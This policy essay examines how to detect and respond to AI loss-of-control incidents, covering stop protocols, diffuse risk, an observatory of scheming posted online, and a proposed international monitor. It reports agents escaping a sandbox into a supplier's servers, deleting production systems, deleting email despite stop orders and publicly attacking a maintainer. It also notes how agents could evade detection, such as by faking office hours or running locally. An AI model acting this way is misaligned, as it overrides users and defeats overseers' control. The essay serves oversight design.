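> The unit sent warning 7, at level 3, to the duty official at 04:00, with a copy to the developer's head of security. The official confirmed receipt by phone at 04:04. The unit thinks there is about a 70% chance that agents in a hacking test have left their sandbox and entered a software supplier's servers. The developer's monitor recorded outgoing traffic at 01:10, and the supplier, which had not heard about the traffic, reported logins from the same addresses at 03:20. The unit has not seen the agents'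 transcripts and doesn't know whether they took anything. An authorised test of the supplier's security would explain both signs, but neither company has found a record of one. The official has until 05:00 to confirm or cancel the level 3 stop, which starts then if there is no answer. If the stop is needless, the developer would lose about a day's work on four training runs. Waiting until the morning meeting would give the agents five more hours. The next review is at 12:00. The unit will recommend a lower level if the transcripts show that the agents never reached the supplier. The official confirmed the stop at 04:35 because the supplier's records match the developer's.

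The agents now stop unless the official cancels the stop in writing before 05:00. The drawback is an occasional needless stop. At the same illustrative rates, a unit watching five developers would see a first sign three or four times a year and both signs about once every two years, and would needlessly stop a developer's runs about once every seven years. If false alarms were twice as common for both signs, needless stops would be four times as frequent, so the two sides should revise the thresholds once they have real figures.

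In the United States the agreement would rest on the developer's consent, but two proposals would change that. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would require developers of certain powerful systems to be able to shut them down and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a panel of experts convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom wants state officials to be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The panel also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

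The Force could write a table like this one without waiting for either. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* says Clayton's duties include developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". The companies that signed the September accord could agree to the thresholds before the review ends in February.

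## What do these units miss when the risk is spread over many places?

A developer can agree to stop a training run when a warning reaches a certain level, but this helps only if the danger comes from that run. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, describes AI risks that cross companies and borders and build up over time. Such diffuse risks come from many developers, users or small events, none of them decisive alone, so a unit that watches one company is badly placed to notice them.

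### Many developers, many users, many small steps

Risk spreads across developers mainly through open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of about three months. Someone who downloads one can run it on private machines, remove its safeguards and retrain it. The original developer has no logs of what happens next and can't switch the model off. An embedded evaluator could study such a model before its release, but would learn nothing about its use afterwards.

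Risk spreads across users when thousands of organisations connect the same model to systems that nobody tested it with. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) cite an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. A coding agent assigned a routine bug fix chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, causing 13 hours of disruption. Full details are not public, but a monitor at the company that trained the underlying model might well have seen nothing odd, because engineers delete and rebuild environments all the time. Contractors can also spread risk. One testing firm's mistake apparently affected both Anthropic and Meta.

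Risk also spreads over time. Bollinger and colleagues observe that once agents prove useful, people check their work less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Each step looks sensible to the people who take it, and this can happen without an agent evading anyone.

An alarm that detects only sudden changes will miss a gradual decline. Suppose a company's staff review 90% of the changes an agent makes to its software, and the share falls by three percentage points a month. An alarm set to detect a fall of ten points in one month would still not have gone off after two years, when staff would be reviewing only 18% of the changes. A better alarm adds up each month's shortfall from the original 90%. The running total reaches 3, 9, 18 and then 30 points in the first four months, so an alarm set at 30 goes off while staff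 still review 78%. Statisticians have used such running totals since the 1950s to catch slow faults in factories. The company may have a good reason for the decline, but once the alarm goes off, somebody has to state it.

### The closure of Alec Station

In late 2005 the CIA disbanded Alec Station, the unit that had followed Osama bin Laden since 1996, and moved its analysts to other jobs in the Counterterrorist Center. Mark Mazzetti reported the closure in the *New York Times* in July 2006. Intelligence officials told him that al-Qaeda had become less hierarchical and that they were increasingly worried about groups it inspired but didn't direct.

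This reasoning had some merit. A mostly local network had bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, killing nearly 200 people, and a unit built around one man would have had little reason to follow its members. The CIA also said it was looking for bin Laden as hard as ever. Its analysts still worked on terrorism, so the agency kept their knowledge.

Michael Scheuer, the unit's first chief, told Mazzetti that the closure would weaken operations against al-Qaeda. Later evidence supported part of his case. Investigators tied the London bombings of July 2005 and a 2006 plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic to al-Qaeda operatives in Pakistan. In July 2007, American intelligence agencies judged that al-Qaeda had protected or rebuilt key parts of its ability to attack the United States, including its top leadership. The looser network had formed alongside the old organisation without replacing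 it.

Scholars disagreed about the same evidence. Marc Sageman argued in *Leaderless Jihad* (2008) that the main threat now came from self-organised local groups, and Bruce Hoffman replied in *Foreign Affairs* that al-Qaeda's leaders still mattered a great deal. Letters that American forces took from bin Laden's house in 2011 partly supported both views. In them, bin Laden was still proposing attacks, but he also complained about affiliates he couldn't control.

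The CIA found the house by tracing a courier after the unit had closed, so the closure did not end the search, and nobody can say whether the unit would have found him sooner. An AI agency that is considering closing its developer teams because open-weight models have caught up should first check whether the danger at the developers has shrunk, since a new threat elsewhere doesn't mean that it has.

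### Twelve analysts and thirty firms

How much a narrow unit misses depends on where the incidents happen. Suppose a unit detects 80% of the incidents at the firms it watches and none elsewhere. If those firms produce 90% of all incidents, the unit catches 72% of the total (0.8 × 0.9). If their share falls to 40%, it catches 32%. The unit might not notice the decline, because it would still be catching 80% of the incidents at the firms it watches.

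The unit could watch more firms, but it would soon run out of people. Twelve analysts split evenly provide four for each of three firms, but only 0.4 for each of thirty. Suppose each analyst assigned to a firm finds a third of the incidents that the others there have missed. Four analysts would then find about 80% of the firm's incidents, since 1 − (2/3)⁴ is about 0.80. At the same rate, 0.4 of an analyst would find about 15%.

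The table compares the two ways of using the twelve analysts. The last column adds a cheap monitor that catches 10% of incidents at any firm, independently of what the analysts catch.

| Share of incidents at the three largest firms | Twelve analysts at those three | Twelve analysts spread over all thirty | Twelve at the three, plus the cheap monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 15% | 75% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 39% |
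| 10% | 8% | 15% | 17% |

Spreading the analysts evenly is a poor response even when most incidents happen outside the three firms. If those firms produce 40% of incidents, the narrow unit still catches twice as many as the spread-out one, and it falls behind only when their share is below about 19%. Moving a single analyst from a large firm to a small one doesn't help at 40% either, because it would reduce total coverage by 1.3 percentage points at the large firm and add only 0.7 at the small one.

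The cheap monitor adds three points when the risk is concentrated and seven when 60% of incidents happen at the smaller firms. Methods whose cost doesn't rise with each added firm are therefore better suited to diffuse risk. But the calculation counts every incident equally, so it understates the case for keeping the analysts at the three largest firms if the worst incidents happen there.

### Sound firms in an unsound system

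Even a unit that covered every firm could miss a danger that comes from what the firms have in common. Bank supervisors learned this in 2008. For example, a bank with $100 of assets and $95 of debts has $5 of its own capital, or 5% of its assets. If its assets lose 1% of their value, it has $99 of assets and $4 of capital. To get back to 5%, it has to sell $19 of assets and repay debt, which leaves it with $80 of assets. This is prudent for one bank, but if every bank holds similar assets and sells at once, prices fall again and they all take new losses. A supervisor who visited each bank separately might find nothing wrong with its decision to sell.

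Supervisors call the firm-by-firm approach micro-prudential and the system-wide approach macro-prudential. They adopted more macro-prudential measures after the crisis. For example, under Basel III, a set of international bank rules, national authorities can make banks hold extra capital when lending across the economy grows unusually fast.

AI developers can share weaknesses too. Suppose that each of ten developers has a 2% chance each year of agents escaping from a test. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of escapes at five or more developers in the same year is less than one in a million. If all ten use the same faulty test software, and the 2% is the chance that the fault causes escapes that year, the chance of escapes at all ten is one in 50. Anyone who examines the developers one at a time would find the same 2% risk at each developer in both cases.

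In July 2026, Mehta based a proposal on this parallel. Developers would report dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control and security breaches to a government coordinator, which would look for connections between the reports. The coordinator would also track what the developers have in common, including base models, training data, cloud providers, test suites, outside tools and staff who move between companies. Two patterns that no single developer could see would count as warnings: the same jailbreak working at two developers within one reporting period, and several developers crossing a danger threshold at about the same time.

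The second part of the proposal sets safeguards in proportion to risk, much as banks hold capital in proportion to the risk of their assets. One measure, called effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. *A* is the model's autonomy, and *R* is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. Both *A* and *R* range from 0 to 1. Models with higher scores would get tighter network isolation, fewer tools and more independent audits.

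The formula can understate the risk from the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. A commercial model with a *C* of 1, an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.5 scores 0.45. A research prototype with twice the computing and full autonomy, but a reach of 0.01 because it runs in a sandbox, scores only 0.02. OpenAI's prototype also ran in a sandbox, but it escaped. Mehta anticipates this problem and includes a minimum reach for very capable models. With a minimum of 0.2, the prototype would score 0.4, almost as much as the commercial model. Its score therefore depends heavily on the minimum, which nobody has yet chosen.

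A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, with less weight for testers who have less access or independence. An hour from an independent expert who can only send the model questions counts a fifth as much as an hour from one who can examine its internals, so 1,000 hours of question-only testing count as 200. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. A third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

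Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. An auditor can check a bank's assets against its debts, but AI capability has no equivalent accounts. A bank's trading partners charge it more when it looks risky, and a central bank can lend to it in an emergency, but nobody can do the equivalent for an AI system that is spreading. Banking regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure how banks were connected, while AI capabilities change within weeks or months. Developers could also adjust their estimates to get a lower score, as banks have done.

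A coordinator with this much information could also abuse it. Mehta warns that a government might use safety reports to find out what companies can build, or to punish companies that fall out of favour. The proposal would limit by law what officials may do with the reports and require legislators to renew the system periodically.

Common rules can also create the risk they are meant to reduce, by giving every developer the same weakness. If a regulator persuaded every developer to adopt the same monitoring software, a model that learned to fool it at one company could fool it at all of them. Some variety in safeguards is worth keeping, even if one product looks better than the rest.

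### What users post about their AI systems

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has built a cheap monitor of roughly the kind in the table. Its Loss of Control Observatory collects conversations with AI systems that users have posted on X (formerly Twitter) and searches them for scheming, in which a system covertly pursues its own goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an order to stop. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the work from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. UK AISI funded the prototype.

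| Stage | What happens | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A search finds posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| First filter | A cheap AI model removes irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 scores the evidence from 0 to 9, and only posts with 5 or more stay | 895 posts |
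| Removing duplicates | Software and reviewers merge posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

In the strongest case, which scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Its owner later released its instructions, which included no direction to do anything like this. In a more typical case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user told it to stop.

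Most of the harm was small or reversible, but some users permanently lost data. The most serious allegation, made in a lawsuit, links a chatbot to a murder-suicide. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't consider this a clear example of scheming, even if the allegation is true.

The observatory counted 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, 4.9 times as many. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold, so growing public interest in the subject doesn't explain most of the increase. Several developers released more capable agents during those months, and more people began using them. The observatory has no count of how often people used agents without incident. If use grew fivefold, agents may have misbehaved no more often per task in March than in October.

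The figure of 698 incidents is also uncertain. Nearly three quarters of them scored exactly 5, which means that misbehaviour is a better explanation than ordinary error, but the evidence is incomplete, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about the post. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have pursued its own goal or misunderstood the request, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this ambiguity perhaps the most fundamental difficulty with their data. Screenshots can also be fake, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

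They checked the scoring on 52 posts, where Claude agreed with the human reviewers' consensus slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but 52 posts are too few to measure a small error rate, and even a small error rate matters here because only about one post in 200 passed. If Claude wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 1,000, errors would make up about 180 of the 895 posts that passed. Such errors wouldn't explain the growth in cases, though. At a constant rate, they would add about 31 cases in the first month and 53 in the last, so the real increase would be larger than 4.9 times. Having another company's model score the posts about Claude would also be sensible.

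Other errors make the count too low. The observatory covers only one network, whose users include many software developers, and it depends on someone noticing the behaviour and choosing to post about it. Employees often can't share what happened at work. The observatory still found many incidents that the AI Incident Database had missed because it relies heavily on news reports.

A standing unit at a developer and an observatory of this kind would catch few of the same incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working in a test, so there was no customer to post a screenshot. The email user had no reason to tell a government office, and a team at the developer would have had to find one bad session among millions of ordinary ones.

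### Other traces in public

Bollinger and colleagues, working with the London-based programme Arcadia Impact, asked in June 2026 what else outsiders could look for. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. They considered two scenarios, an agent that escapes and gathers resources, and an authorised system that slowly exceeds its role inside an institution. They would give the second priority because today's systems already have the abilities it requires. The paper lists 12 traces and rates how easily an outsider could observe each one and how much it would reveal.

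| Ease of observing | Value if observed | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Users' transcripts of disobedient or manipulative AI; far more work than a task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal |
| Medium | High | Network traffic to the companies that run powerful models; plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing |
| Low, but high with regulatory access | High | Unexpected connections, or copies of a system on other machines |
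| High | Medium | Budgets, purchases and regulatory filings; public code and leaked passwords; incident databases |
| Medium | Medium | Suppliers' security records; habits in how agents set up their infrastructure; decisions that bypass the usual people |
| Medium | Low | Activity without human pauses |

The last trace scores low because an agent can easily imitate office hours. One agent worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do, but a later agent could be told to take regular breaks.

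The paper's most promising idea is to monitor network traffic to the few large cloud providers, since an escaped agent that needs a powerful model probably has to send its requests to one of them. Bollinger and colleagues call this the most reliable place to detect such an agent, and write that monitors could watch it without special access. This is hard to reconcile with their own rating of medium and their statement that the cloud providers are the ones who can see the traffic. An outsider would need the providers' cooperation or a law that required it. The method also fails if the agent runs an open-weight model on private machines, and Bollinger and colleagues concede that a fully local agent is almost invisible from outside.

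Network traffic doesn't help detect an authorised system that drifts, because all of its traffic is permitted. The paper suggests looking at purchases, budgets and staff changes, much as investigators do for procurement fraud. If a hospital bought more and more services that its scheduling agent had recommended, and cut the staff who used to check the recommendations, public records might show both changes, but not whether the hospital's managers had made a good decision.

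In June, Bollinger and colleagues could not test the list against a real loss of control because nobody had confirmed one. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a noticeboard later provided a partial test. A monitor that searched for activity at an inhuman pace could have seen the agents' edits two months before the attack on Hugging Face, without needing anyone's permission. This suggests that even the lowest-value trace is worth collecting, although the monitor would have had to be watching a rather obscure wiki.

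### An international monitor

Bollinger and colleagues want a permanent, federated international body to collect these traces. Governments, AI institutes, universities, charities and individual investigators would contribute findings to it under shared standards. It would not regulate companies or manage emergencies. Institutes such as UK AISI would help it get information that isn't public. Bollinger and colleagues estimate an initial cost of around $50 million over two or three years, so each year would cost roughly twice CAISI's annual appropriation.

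The money would come mainly from charitable foundations, because the monitor wouldn't be credible if it depended on the companies it was watching. But foundations can lose interest, they aren't accountable to voters, and most of those that fund AI safety are American or British. The paper therefore proposes limiting how much any one funder or region may contribute.

The monitor would have no power to demand records, and according to the paper, few companies are likely to volunteer them. It would also be an attractive target for spies. If it published the exact signs it looked for, a capable agent could avoid them, so the paper proposes sharing the details only within restricted groups. That would reduce the number of volunteers who could help, weakening one of the design's main advantages.

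A federated monitor would also need staff to check reports before passing them on, because some would be false. One specialist warned that AI companies have commercial reasons to encourage dramatic stories about their products. On a social network advertised as only for AI agents, people seem to have run or directed many of the accounts.

It also couldn't rely on national reporting systems, because most countries have hardly begun to build them. The World Internet Conference report examined 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Some governments may have arrangements they don't publicise, but these don't help investigators in other countries.

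### Canada's missing alerts

Public health agencies have more experience with diffuse risk, since a new disease can appear in almost any town. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) has searched the world's news for signs of outbreaks since the late 1990s. Its software collects thousands of articles a day in several languages, and a small team of analysts decides which deserve attention. The analysts write a daily report for Canadian officials. They also used to alert subscribers around the world, including the World Health Organization, to especially worrying events.

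The alerts stopped in May 2019 and didn't resume until August 2020, after Grant Robertson reported in the *Globe and Mail* that they had stopped. Canada's health minister appointed an independent panel led by Margaret Bloodworth, a former national security adviser, and the panel delivered its final report in 2021.

The panel found that the network had kept monitoring for outbreaks. Its analysts noticed reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019 and included them in the daily report to Canadian officials. The panel saw no sign that the network could have spotted the outbreak earlier from public sources. But the network sent no international alert about the disease, later named COVID-19. Approval of alerts had moved from the network's staff to senior managers, and the panel found that the process lacked clear procedures.

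The missing alert probably made little difference to the pandemic, because news of the Wuhan cases was already spreading and the World Health Organization was asking China about them. A missing alert could have mattered in an outbreak that fewer people had noticed. Many subscribers were outside Canada, and the Canadian managers who controlled the alerts bore little of the harm when none were sent. A federated AI monitor would have the same problem if one country's officials had to approve warnings for everyone.

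Someone outside the network could have caught the lapse by counting its alerts. If a network normally sends 20 alerts a year at random times, three months without one would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. An AI monitor could publish the number of alerts it sends each month, and send a test alert in any month without real ones, so that subscribers can tell a quiet month from a broken system.

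### Are the gravest risks still concentrated?

A defender of single-company units can reply that most of these diffuse incidents are minor and that the dangerous models are still in a few places. The evidence for this is fairly good. Developers have the most powerful models before anyone else can use them, which is one reason Mehta would begin with internal use. Few companies can afford to train at the frontier, and a few cloud providers handle most of the computing that such models need after training. OpenAI never publicly released the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

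The observatory's results also support this conclusion. In five months of posts from users of many products, it found no catastrophe and no case that scored 9. If ordinary use were already causing disasters, they would be hard to miss. The public record of 2026 is weaker evidence, because smaller companies may have had similar incidents without looking for them.

Concentration doesn't last, however. If a model becomes dangerous at a certain level of ability, the leading developers reach that level first and everyone else reaches it later. With a lag of three months, a capability that three companies control in January could be available for download in April. A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. Human oversight can also slowly erode with weaker models, since people can come to trust a mediocre agent too much.

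A unit inside a leading developer can therefore help with diffuse risk by giving others time to prepare. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. If an open-weight model with similar hacking skills followed three months after the announcement, defenders who learned of Mythos Preview from the announcement would have three months to repair their systems, while those told when internal use began would have about four and a half. The average lag may not hold for hacking, so the unit would have to track the lag in hacking skills. It would also have to be free to warn hospitals, power companies and volunteers who maintain software, and a developer that let the unit in under a promise of confidentiality may object to such warnings.
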